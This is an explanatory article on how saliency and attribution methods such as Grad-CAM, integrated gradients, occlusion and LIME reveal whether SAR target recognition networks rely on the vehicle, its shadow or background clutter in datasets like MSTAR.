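# Which parts of a radar image do SAR target recognition networks use? Saliency and attribution analyses

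## What does a SAR image of a vehicle contain, and what would be the wrong part to use?

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground from echoes that a sensor collects along its flight path. The sensor sends out its own microwaves, so it works at night and through cloud. Armed forces have long wanted machines that can recognise vehicles in SAR images, a task called automatic target recognition (ATR). An ATR program assigns a detected object, here usually a military vehicle, to a class such as T72 tank or ZIL131 truck. Most current ATR programs are neural networks, which learn the image patterns for each class from labelled examples. On the standard benchmark, a set of 1990s images called MSTAR, they classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

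Training labels identify the vehicle but don't mark where it is in the image. Each image also contains the vehicle's shadow and a lot of grass, and a network may base its answer on any of these. To find out which, researchers use attribution methods, which assign shares of a network's output to parts of its input. Many produce a heat map, a picture with a value for each pixel or region.

### From a radar image to a chip

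A radar image can cover a whole landscape, while a vehicle is only a few metres long, so a recognition system narrows the search in steps. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak et al., 1993) describes three. A prescreener picks out candidate spots by their brightness, a discriminator discards those that are natural terrain, and a classifier rejects man-made objects that are not targets and sorts the rest into tanks, armoured personnel carriers and howitzers. The networks discussed here sort vehicles by type, as in that last step. Their usual input is a chip, a small image cut out around one vehicle. The collectors of the benchmark datasets knew where each vehicle stood, so the chips do not depend on a detector finding it.

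Each pixel of a chip records how strongly a small patch of the scene reflects microwaves back to the radar. The image has no colour and shows only part of the vehicle's shape. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021) write in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that an untrained person cannot tell the vehicles apart in these images.

The target region, one of three regions in the chip, contains the vehicle's own radar returns. Surfaces that face the radar reflect the wave straight back and appear bright, while surfaces at other angles deflect it and may barely show. Corners formed by three plates give strong returns over a wide range of viewing angles. The vehicle therefore appears as a cluster of bright points whose pattern changes as it turns.

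Behind the vehicle, as seen from the radar, lies the radar shadow, a dark area that the beam does not reach. Its length follows from plain trigonometry. If the vehicle has height *h* and the radar looks down at an angle *θ* below the horizontal (the depression angle), then on flat ground the shadow has length

*L* = *h* / tan *θ*.

A vehicle 2.5 m high, seen at a depression angle of 15°, casts a shadow of 2.5 / tan 15°, or about 9.3 m. The shadow shrinks to 8.2 m at 17°, and at 45° it is only as long as the vehicle is high. The same formula can be used to estimate an object's height from its shadow, which Malmgren-Hansen and Nobel-Jørgensen (2017) mention in *SARBake Overlays for the MSTAR Dataset* as one use of a good division into regions. At 15° the estimate is fairly precise, because an error of 30 cm in the shadow's length, about the resolution of MSTAR images, changes the height by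 only 8 cm.

Everything else in the chip is clutter, the returns from the ground and vegetation around the vehicle. Clutter usually takes up most of the chip. In ATRNet-STAR, a 2025 vehicle dataset, the chips are 128 by 128 pixels and the median bounding box is 45 by 45 (Shaya, 2026, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*), so the box around the vehicle covers about an eighth of the chip.

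### Why the borders are not clean

In a real radar image, these regions overlap for at least three physical reasons.

One is layover. A radar places echoes by their arrival time, and the top of a tall object can be nearer to the radar than its foot, so the top appears in the image shifted towards the radar. *SpaceNet 6* (2020), a paper on a radar and optical mapping dataset, shows riverbank skyscrapers that seem to jut into the water. The effect on a vehicle is smaller. A point at height *h* shifts towards the radar by *h* tan *θ*. For a height of 2.5 m and an angle of 15°, the shift is 67 cm, or about two resolution cells in MSTAR. At 45°, the shift would be 2.5 m.

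Multipath shifts energy in the opposite direction. A wave that bounces several times, say between the hull, the turret and the ground, can travel farther than the direct echo, so it appears farther from the radar in the image, where one expects shadow or grass. Belloni and colleagues point out that such echoes can carry information about the height of the reflecting parts, and so about the vehicle's three-dimensional structure. Some pixels that look like background may therefore contain information about the vehicle.

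The third reason is speckle. A single resolution cell of grass contains many small reflectors whose echoes reinforce or cancel each other more or less at random, so even a uniform field looks grainy. There may be no visible edge where a weakly reflecting part of the vehicle meets the grass.

Measuring the regions separately requires boundaries between them. For MSTAR, researchers usually use SARbake, by Malmgren-Hansen and Nobel-Jørgensen. Its algorithm uses a 3D model of the vehicle and the radar's viewing angles to label each pixel as target, background or shadow, so nobody has to trace outlines by hand. Because the masks are computed from the model, they can differ from the radar image. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) use them as ground truth in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, but caution that some do not completely match the actual images. If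 a mask misses the edge of a vehicle, blanking out the "target" leaves that edge visible, and any information the network gets from it is counted as a contribution of the clutter.

### The datasets

The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory released MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) in the 1990s. Its standard test has ten classes: the tanks T62 and T72, the lighter armoured vehicles BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60 and BTR70, the self-propelled howitzer 2S1, the anti-aircraft gun ZSU234, the ZIL131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. Networks are trained on chips taken at a depression angle of 17° and tested on chips taken at 15°. The public release that Shaya used has 3,671 training chips and 3,203 test chips. The vehicle sits in the middle of the chip, on open grassland.

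A two-degree change in angle lengthens the shadow of the 2.5 m vehicle by only about a metre and moves the bright points slightly. The test conditions are otherwise close to the training conditions, which is why researchers call this the standard operating condition. Harder protocols, called extended operating conditions, use larger changes of angle or altered vehicles.

SAMPLE, published in 2019, pairs measured chips of vehicles from MSTAR with synthetic chips simulated from computer models. It has 2,690 images of ten vehicle types and was made to test whether a network trained on simulated images can recognise real ones. According to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), simulated data differ from measured data in the clutter, the vehicle's scattering and the speckle.

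The same paper introduces ATRNet-STAR, which Liu and colleagues built as a successor to MSTAR. A drone carrying radars in two frequency bands imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle at four depression angles from 15° to 60°, in five scenes: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The vehicles are off-centre in the chips. In the factory, buildings and roadside trees can hide part of a vehicle, and in the woodland, layover puts the trees' radar returns on top of the vehicle's. The paper reports 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this total counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. Shaya finds 97,375 separate chips in the public release, which is still several times the size of MSTAR.

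### How grass can identify a tank

In MSTAR, the grass around a vehicle contains information about which vehicle it is only because of how the data were collected. Each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground while the radar imaged it from different directions, and the passes at 17° and 15° both recorded that patch. The public images come mostly from a single location, so the patches look similar to the eye, but they may differ more to a radar. Li and colleagues note that the height, sparseness and water content of vegetation affect how it scatters microwaves. Suppose the T72 stood in tall, damp grass and the BTR70 in short, dry grass. Every T72 chip in both the training and test sets would then include the texture of tall, damp grass. The vehicle's brightness relative to its surroundings can also indicate its class in this way.

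Training rewards a network for using any pattern that correlates with the labels, including this one, and a texture that fills most of the chip may be easier to learn than an arrangement of bright points that changes whenever the vehicle turns. Such a cue is called a shortcut. It separates the classes in one dataset but fails elsewhere, because it is not a property of the object. Shaya takes the general account from Geirhos and colleagues, who described how networks learn the easiest available cue, which is often not the one their builders intended. A familiar example from ordinary photographs is the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

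Researchers warned about MSTAR before deep learning was used in this field. Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) showed that several ATR methods of the time scored highly by exploiting background clutter shared by the training and test images. According to Shaya, they also warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. The 2004 paper compared results on MSTAR with results on a dataset from the British company QinetiQ, a sensible choice because its vehicles were off-centre and its background clutter was stronger. Yet Liu and colleagues estimate that more than half of all SAR ATR studies still rely on MSTAR.

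A larger dataset does not remove the problem by itself. Liu and colleagues moved their vehicles between recordings, but not often, because of the time and cost. Their standard split randomly assigns 70% of the chips to training and 30% to testing, all from the same five scenes, so the same patch of ground can appear in both sets. They also provide a second split, with training chips from sandstone and bare soil and test chips from the city, the factory and the woodland. A network that has memorised the ground loses its advantage only on this second split.

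The shadow is a fair part of the image to use, even though it is not the vehicle itself, because it depends on the vehicle's height and shape and on a viewing angle that the operator knows. The clutter is the wrong part to use because its link to the vehicle's class depends only on where somebody parked the vehicle in the 1990s. If a T72 drives off to another field, its returns and shadow go with it, but the grass stays behind. If a BTR70 then parks in the same spot, the shadow will have the outline of a BTR70, while the grass would still be associated with the T72.

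A vehicle's surroundings can be legitimate evidence of what it is, provided the association holds where the system will be used. A bulldozer is more likely to be on a building site than in a lake, but nothing suggests that T72s are more likely to be found in settings that resemble one corner of an American test field. The shadow is also legitimate evidence, but it is not always dependable. Its length changes with the depression angle, and Liu and colleagues note that it is less distinct among buildings and trees than in MSTAR. Using pixels marked as clutter is not always a fault either, because multipath and ill-fitting masks put some of the vehicle's signal there.

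### Informative, used, needed

Papers on this subject often conflate three questions about a region of an image: whether it contains information about the class, whether a particular trained network uses the region, and whether that network fails without it. The answer to the first depends only on the data and is the same for every network, while the answers to the other two can differ between networks.

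A toy example shows how much the answers can differ. Let *v* be 1 if the bright returns in a chip look like a T72 and 0 if not, and let *c* be 1 if the grass looks like the T72's patch and 0 if not. In a dataset with an extreme version of MSTAR's flaw, *v* and *c* are always equal. Suppose four networks each answer "T72" when their rule in the first column gives 1, and hiding a region sets that region's cue to 0.

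| Rule | Uses the clutter? | Recognises a T72 with the clutter hidden? | Recognises a T72 with the vehicle hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* | no | yes | no |
| *c* | yes | no | yes |
| *v* or *c* | yes | yes | yes |
| *v* and *c* | yes | no | no |

All four networks have perfect accuracy on complete chips, and the clutter is equally informative in each case, but the first network ignores it. The third uses the clutter without needing it, so an experimenter who hides only the clutter would wrongly conclude that the network does not use this shortcut.

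Shaya trains separate networks on complete chips, on the background alone and on the vehicle alone, which shows what information each region holds. He concludes that on both MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR the vehicle is enough for a high score but not needed for one. This doesn't show which region a network trained on complete chips uses when both are present. Belloni and colleagues instead take one network trained on complete chips and black out regions of the test images, which gives evidence about what that network needs. However, no training chip had the vehicle or the grass blacked out, so the network may fail because the altered images are unlike its training data rather than because a cue is missing.

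## How do attribution methods trace a decision back to parts of the image?

Most attribution methods need only a trained network and a test chip. Blacking out the vehicle, as Belloni and colleagues did, also requires masking the vehicle and choosing beforehand which regions to compare. Some attribution methods compute heat maps from gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes. Others hide parts of the chip, run the network again and compare the outputs.

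Attribution methods usually explain a class score. The last layer of a network computes one score per class, and the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses scores rather than probabilities to generate images that suit a class, because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. But a single class's score can miss what distinguishes vehicles that look alike. Suppose some returns from the turret leave the T72's score unchanged but lower the BMP2's by 5. A heat map for the T72's score will leave those returns blank, even though they may decide the answer.

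### Pixel gradients

Write *S* for the score and *xᵢ* for the brightness of pixel *i*. The gradient ∂*S*/∂*xᵢ* is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, computes it for all pixels in a single backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues used it to replace the network, in the neighbourhood of one image, with a linear function:

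*S*(*x*) ≈ Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + *b*, with *wᵢ* = ∂*S*/∂*xᵢ*.

A gradient saliency map assigns each pixel the value |*wᵢ*|, where *wᵢ* is the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel. This measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in the pixel, so a pixel can have a high value and contribute nothing to the score. For example, if a network computes the score 2*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ for an image with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 100, the gradients are 2 and 0.1. The saliency map ranks the first pixel far above the second, but the whole score of 10 comes from the second.

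Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value corrects this. The input-times-gradient method assigns pixel *i* the amount

*xᵢ* · ∂*S*/∂*xᵢ*,

which is 0 and 10 in the example. It answers roughly how much the score would fall if the pixel's value dropped to zero, judging by the slope at the present value. For a linear network without a constant term the amounts add up exactly to the score. For other networks there is in general no such guarantee, according to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that puts the main methods into one notation.

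Multiplying the gradient by the input emphasizes bright pixels in radar images. A corner on a vehicle can return a hundred times as much energy as the grass next to it. If a network had the same gradient at every pixel, its input-times-gradient map would be a copy of the chip, with a bright vehicle in the middle, and a viewer could easily conclude that the network had singled out the vehicle. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, blame the multiplication for the method's poor result in a test by Adebayo and colleagues, where it still produced convincing maps after the network's weights were replaced with random numbers. (Sarpong and Commey list the method as having passed that test.) Multiplication can also hide the role of dark pixels, including those in the radar shadow, because an input value near zero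 keeps the product near zero even if the network relies on that pixel.

### Integrated gradients

Both methods use the slope at a single point, and the slope there can be zero for a pixel that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network of one input:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*).

ReLU, the most common building block of image networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output of 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) therefore rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and stays at 1 for larger *x*. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is input times gradient, although the input raised the output from 0 to 1. Something similar could happen with a strong radar return. If part of a network responds to a bright point above some threshold but no more strongly to a brighter one, the attribution map can be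 blank at the brightest point on the vehicle.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the slopes along the way from a reference image *x*′ to the actual image *x*. The attribution of pixel *i* is

(*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ* d*t*.

For image networks, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a black reference image, so a chip fades in from black as *t* goes from 0 to 1. In the one-input example, the input goes from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral over *t* is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full rise in the output. The attributions always add up to *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

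Integrated gradients divides the difference in score between the image and a reference image among the pixels. A different reference image can give a different division, and a pixel with the same value in both images always gets zero. Sundararajan and colleagues argued from a list of reasonable requirements that their method was the only suitable one of its kind. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) gave four sets of requirements that single it out within a class of methods. These results don't establish whether black is the right reference image for a radar chip in which black areas carry information.

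### From pixels to feature maps

Heat maps computed at the pixel level tend to look like noise, and they may also hardly depend on the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which a gradient-based pixel method gives nearly the same heat map for both animals. Class activation map (CAM) methods avoid this by working near the network's output.

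A convolutional network passes the image through a series of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input and produces one feature map per filter, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each place. The grids get coarser from layer to layer, and the patterns get more complex. Zhou and colleagues devised the original CAM for networks that finish in one particular way, by averaging each of the last feature maps over all its cells and computing the score as a weighted sum of the averages. Let *Aₖ*(*i*, *j*) be the value of feature map *k* in cell (*i*, *j*), *Z* the number of cells and *wₖ* the weight that the class gives to map *k*. Leaving out any constant term,

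*S* = Σₖ *wₖ* · (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ *Aₖ*(*i*, *j*) = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ *wₖAₖ*(*i*, *j*) ].

The method only changes the order of the sums. The expression in square brackets has one value per cell, and these values are the heat map. For this kind of network, each value measures exactly how much the features in that cell add to the score.

Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks that finish differently and so have no weights *wₖ*. Selvaraju and colleagues put the average gradient over the feature map in their place:

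*αₖ* = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*S*/∂*Aₖ*(*i*, *j*), and the heat map is ReLU( Σₖ *αₖAₖ* ).

The ReLU removes cells that count against the class. Plotting software then usually rescales the map so that its highest value is 1. A red patch therefore marks the largest value in that map, however small it was before rescaling, and colours cannot be compared between chips.

A grid of two by two cells is enough to try this out. Let one feature map have the values 4, 0, 0, 2, reading from top left to bottom right, and a gradient of 0.5 in every cell. Let another have the values 0, 0, 0, 2 and a gradient of −1 in every cell. The averages are 0.5 and −1, so the weighted sum is

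0.5 · (4, 0, 0, 2) − 1 · (0, 0, 0, 2) = (2, 0, 0, −1),

and after the ReLU only the top left cell remains, with a value of 2. This is a good account of the network. The top left cell raised the score by 2 and the bottom right cell lowered it by 1.

The averaging did no harm there because the gradient was the same throughout each feature map. In a network with a linear head, one linear layer turns the last feature maps into scores, and the gradient in each cell is the weight that the layer gives to that cell. The gradient can therefore change from cell to cell within a single feature map.

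| Cell | Value | Gradient | Value × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | +1 | +3 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The feature map adds 3 − 1 = 2 to the score, but its gradients average to zero, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by zero and produces a blank heat map. Raising the top left gradient from +1 to +5 makes the average 1, so Grad-CAM reproduces the feature map (3, 0, 0, 1). It then marks the bottom right cell as support for the class, even though that cell takes 1 off the score. If that cell lies on grass, a researcher would report that the network uses the clutter as evidence for the T72, when the clutter lowers the T72 score.

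HiResCAM, by Draelos and Carin, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each cell's value by that cell's own gradient and adds up the products over the feature maps:

Σₖ *Aₖ*(*i*, *j*) · ∂*S*/∂*Aₖ*(*i*, *j*).

In the example, HiResCAM gives the last column of the table, +3 at the top left and −1 at the bottom right. With a linear head, the network adds up these same products to get the score, so each product is exactly what its cell contributed. This holds only for the last convolutional layer and only with a linear head. If the network averages its feature maps before the last layer, as ResNets and DenseNets do, the gradient is constant over each map, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same picture. For older designs such as VGG, which end in several fully connected layers, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to show what each cell contributed.

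Draelos and Carin measured how far Grad-CAM's maps were from the actual contributions on a standard set of photographs, using two networks they had altered to have a linear head. The distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero, because the products it computes are the actual contributions in such a network. They also asked 42 online workers to compare the two kinds of map for 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, the workers judged the Grad-CAM maps bigger, rounder and better focused on the object, even though these maps were less accurate.

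The gap could be wide on MSTAR. Because the vehicle sits in the middle of every chip, a linear head can learn very different weights for the same feature at the centre and at the edge, and averaging over the feature map mixes them. The evidence from photographs doesn't show how often this happens in radar networks, but the possibility is a reason to check a network's final layers before trusting its Grad-CAM maps.

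### How much ground one cell covers

A CAM-type heat map has only one value for each cell in the layer it comes from. The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues studied end in grids of 14 by 14 cells. A small network that halves the grid four times reduces a chip of 128 by 128 pixels to 8 by 8 cells, each 16 pixels wide. MSTAR's pixels are about 20 cm apart (closer than its 30 cm resolution, because the images are oversampled), so each cell is about 3.2 m wide, roughly the width of an armoured vehicle.

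MSTAR's vehicles stand at the centre of the image, where the four middle cells of an 8 by 8 heat map meet. Those cells cover about 6.5 by 6.5 m. A tank with a 7 by 3.5 m hull, lined up with the grid, fills only a little over half of that area, and the rest is grass or shadow. Even if only these four cells light up, the heat map doesn't show whether the network used the tank or the ground right beside it.

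The printed heat maps look much finer than this because software enlarges the grid to the size of the chip by bilinear interpolation. The interpolation turns a single lit cell into a round, smooth-edged spot that fades out one cell's width from its center, so the spot is about 6.5 m across, nearly the length of the tank. Enlarging the chip itself doesn't help much either. Many researchers stretch their chips to 224 by 224 pixels to suit networks made for photographs, but a ResNet then ends in a 7 by 7 grid whose cells are each about 3.7 m wide on the ground.

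Each cell also depends on more of the chip than the square it occupies in the picture. Each filter combines values from neighbouring positions, so the input area behind a cell grows with depth. In a network with four rounds of one 3 by 3 filter layer followed by a halving, the input area of a final cell is 46 by 46 pixels, or more than 9 m by 9 m, and extends 15 pixels (3 m) beyond the cell's square on every side. The value of a cell drawn over grass can therefore come from the side of the vehicle 2 m away, and grass can contribute to the value of a cell drawn over the vehicle. In VGG-16, a deeper network, the input area of a cell in the last convolutional layer is 196 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole chip. HiResCAM shows exactly how much each cell contributed, but not which pixels gave the cell its value.

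A heat map taken from an earlier layer has smaller cells, each computed from a smaller area of the image. However, the patterns in earlier layers are less specific to a class, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gets worse at telling classes apart when it uses earlier layers. Some researchers have instead built CAM variants for SAR that outline the vehicle more sharply.

### Hiding one patch at a time

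Zeiler and Fergus introduced the sliding-window occlusion test in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find out whether a network recognises the object in a photograph or just its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In one example the network recognised a Pomeranian with a ball. With the square over the dog's face, the probability dropped and the network's answer became "tennis ball". As a formula, the attribution of a patch *p* is

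*S*(*x*) − *S*(*x* with *p* hidden),

with either the score or the probability as *S*. It answers a plain question, namely what the output loses when this patch disappears and everything else stays. The test needs no gradients, so it works on a program whose inner workings are secret. It does need many runs. Moving a 16-pixel square over a 128-pixel chip in steps of 4 pixels takes 29 × 29 = 841 runs, against one forward pass and part of a backward pass for Grad-CAM.

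Zeiler and Fergus concluded from three such examples that their network was locating the objects, because hiding the object made the correct class much less probable. The drop shows that the network needed the object, but a network that also needed the surroundings would show the same drop. Testing whether the network uses the surroundings requires hiding them too.

Covering a radar chip with a small square, one position at a time, can understate how much a network relies on background clutter. A square 16 pixels wide covers 1/64 of the chip. It may hide several of the bright points that identify a vehicle, but on grass it hides only a small sample of a texture that continues across most of the chip. A network that relies on this texture can use the rest just as well, so the score may barely drop at any position on the clutter even though the clutter as a whole matters a great deal. Larger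 squares reduce this bias but blur the map. The colour of the square also affects the result, particularly where the chip is already dark.

### LIME and the trouble with superpixels

LIME hides several parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, and for images it runs as follows. A segmentation program divides the image into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. LIME then makes many altered copies of the image in which a random selection of superpixels is grey, and it records the network's output for each copy. Finally it fits a linear model to the results. If *zⱼ* is 1 when superpixel *j* is visible and 0 when it is grey, the model is

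*g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + Σ *wⱼzⱼ*,

and LIME chooses the weights that make

Σ *π*(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

as small as possible, where the sum runs over the copies and *f*(*z*) is the network's output. The factor *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²) shrinks as the distance *D* between the copy and the original grows, so copies with little hidden count for more. A limit on the number of superpixels with a nonzero weight, ten in one of the paper's examples, keeps the result readable.

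The weights *wⱼ* are the attributions. They define the simple sum of superpixels that best imitates the network on partly hidden copies of this image. When no simple sum imitates it well, the weights mean little, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, though one can measure and report the misfit. The copies are a random sample, so a second run can give somewhat different weights, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting LIME's model.

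In a photograph, a superpixel often follows the edge of something, such as a car door or a patch of sky, because neighbouring pixels on one surface have similar colours. In a radar image, speckle makes neighbouring pixels on the same surface differ. If the image is unaveraged, the standard deviation of pixel intensity across a uniform field is as large as the mean. Parts of the vehicle can also be no brighter than grass. A segmentation program that relies mainly on brightness therefore tends to produce ragged fragments that follow the speckle, and it may join a dim part of the hull to the grass next to it. If the program is set to prefer compact patches, it produces blocks that ignore the vehicle's outline. Either way, one segment can contain both vehicle and clutter, and because LIME gives the segment a single weight, the weight doesn't show which of the two the network used.

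Coarse segments also mix the vehicle with its background, even without speckle. In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) applied nine attribution methods to six networks trained on SAMPLE. For one method, KernelSHAP, a relative of LIME that estimates Shapley values, they divided the chips into squares, some of which covered both part of the vehicle and the ground next to it. They say this is why the KernelSHAP maps were less concentrated on the vehicle than those of other methods. Masks of the vehicle, shadow and clutter can replace superpixels if they are available.

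Even perfect segments would miss cues that are spread across the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, which no selection of superpixels can explain. For a SAR network, the brightness of a chip's clutter or the grain of its speckle could be such a cue.

### Five methods on one small network

The methods can disagree about a network even when all of them work as intended. Suppose a chip has a vehicle cue of strength *v* = 1 and a clutter cue of strength *c* = 3, and hiding a region sets its cue to 0. One network's score is the smaller of the two cues, so a high score requires both, while another network's score is the larger, so either cue is enough. The table gives each method's attributions when integrated gradients uses zero as its reference and LIME weights all four possible copies of the chip equally.

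| Method | Needs both: vehicle | Needs both: clutter | Either will do: vehicle | Either will do: clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input × gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| LIME | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

For the network that needs both cues, the three gradient methods assign no credit to the clutter, although hiding the clutter removes the entire score. This happens because the vehicle cue is weaker all the way from the reference to the chip, so small changes to the clutter cue never affect the result. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function and numbers to compare integrated gradients with Shapley values, which would split the credit equally, and they call the choice between the two somewhat subjective. The choice seems less subjective when the goal is to predict whether the network will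 fail on different ground. For that purpose, the zero is misleading, and occlusion is useful because it shows that the score depends on the clutter.

For the network that accepts either cue, occlusion assigns the vehicle an attribution of zero, because hiding one region at a time misses a cue that the network uses but doesn't need. LIME credits the vehicle in this network only because it also uses copies of the image with both regions hidden or only the clutter hidden. If LIME's distance factor gives very little weight to the copy with both regions hidden, its attributions approach those of occlusion in both networks.

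Such disagreement is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that disagreement between methods is evidence about the network only if the methods use the same reference image, path and way of hiding parts of the image. Two SAR studies, one using Grad-CAM and the other occlusion, could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the clutter even if they examined the same network.

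## Do heat maps show SAR classifiers using the vehicle or the clutter?

Researchers who made heat maps of MSTAR networks have reached opposite conclusions. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% test accuracy and, according to Shaya, found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth also used Grad-CAM in *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), but concluded that their network used only information from the target.

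### What the maps showed

*Deep learning-based explainable target classification for synthetic aperture radar images* (Mandeep, Pannu and Malhi, 2020) lists Heiligers and Huizing's network as having four convolutional layers, two pooling layers and one fully connected layer. A pooling layer usually halves the grid's width and height, so each cell of the last feature maps was probably about 4 pixels, or 80 cm, wide. That makes it less likely that the clutter finding came from coarse cells that covered both the side of a tank and the grass next to it.

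The two researchers also used masks to separate the regions. Shaya gives their accuracies as 97.2% with only the vehicle visible and 77.0% with only the shadow. The vehicle alone was therefore enough for almost full accuracy, yet Grad-CAM highlighted the grass for most classes.

In *Perspective on Explainable SAR Target Recognition*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a network of five blocks, each with a convolution, a ReLU and a pooling step. It classified 99.90% of the training chips and 93.80% of the test chips correctly. Their Grad-CAM map of one correctly classified T72 has high values on the vehicle and on part of the background, from which they inferred that the decision did not depend entirely on the target region. They thought radar physics was needed to judge whether the network had a good reason to use the background.

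Panati and colleagues, at the German research organisation Fraunhofer, used Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values (a region's average contribution to the output over all orders in which the regions can be added). They present their result as a correction of earlier work that they say had shown classification based solely on clutter. Some of that work is compatible with their result. Some earlier researchers trained networks on clutter alone and got better results than chance, but a network trained on complete chips could still ignore the clutter. Heiligers and Huizing, however, examined a network trained on complete chips, so for six classes their result does conflict with the Fraunhofer result, unless the two networks differed.

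Later heat maps don't settle the question. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) compares six attribution methods on MSTAR and concludes that the shadow and scattered bright spots matter as well as the target region. Li, Chen and colleagues mapped five T72 chips with their own CAM variant, CS-CAM, and found that a VGG-16 network with 98.0% accuracy relied mainly on the vehicle.

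The studies that used only LIME add little on this question. Mandeep and colleagues trained a network with three convolutional layers on eight MSTAR classes and reported an accuracy of 98.78%. They then used LIME to outline the superpixels that supported the predicted class, first coarsely and then in more detail. They judged the outlines by eye and didn't measure how much of the outlined area lay on the vehicle. In *LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images*, Oveis, Giusti and colleagues (2023) turned LIME's output into a number that an operator can read alongside the class score. They used it to study how target features and irrelevant background correlations affect results on MSTAR, and to choose which old examples to keep when a network has to learn new classes.

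### What could explain the contradiction

Neither Heiligers and Huizing nor Panati and colleagues appear to have tested the other group's network. Other researchers have varied some of the likely causes of the disagreement, but mostly for other reasons.

How much a network relies on clutter varies with its architecture. In their 2023 study of MSTAR, Li and colleagues estimated how much of the class score came from each region in eight networks. The clutter's share ranged from 27% in AM-CNN, a network designed for SAR, to 50% in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern network for photographs. These two networks had similar test accuracies, 97.2% and 98.2%, so networks that perform about equally well can rely on clutter to very different degrees. Since the share was at least 27% in all eight, a different architecture would not by itself explain a network in which clutter plays no role.

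Preprocessing and pretraining also affect how much a network relies on clutter. The official tool that converts MSTAR data to ordinary image files also enhances the contrast, and Li and colleagues found that this made A-ConvNet, another small SAR network, rely less on clutter. They also found that pretraining ConvNeXt-Tiny on photographs reduced its reliance on clutter and raised its test accuracy from 55% to 98%. Li, Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 from random weights, from weights learned on photographs and from weights learned on radar images of aircraft. In the heat maps for the one chip they show, both pretrained networks responded less to the background near the edges.

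Nobody seems to have compared heat maps across different chip sizes, although there are good reasons to. A tighter crop leaves less grass to learn from. MSTAR's original chips also differ in size between classes. Mandeep and colleagues resized theirs, which were 54 to 198 pixels across, to 200 by 200, stretching some almost fourfold and others hardly at all. Stretching makes the speckle coarser, so the network could have used the coarseness to identify the class. Shaya avoids this by cropping every chip to its central 128 by 128 pixels.

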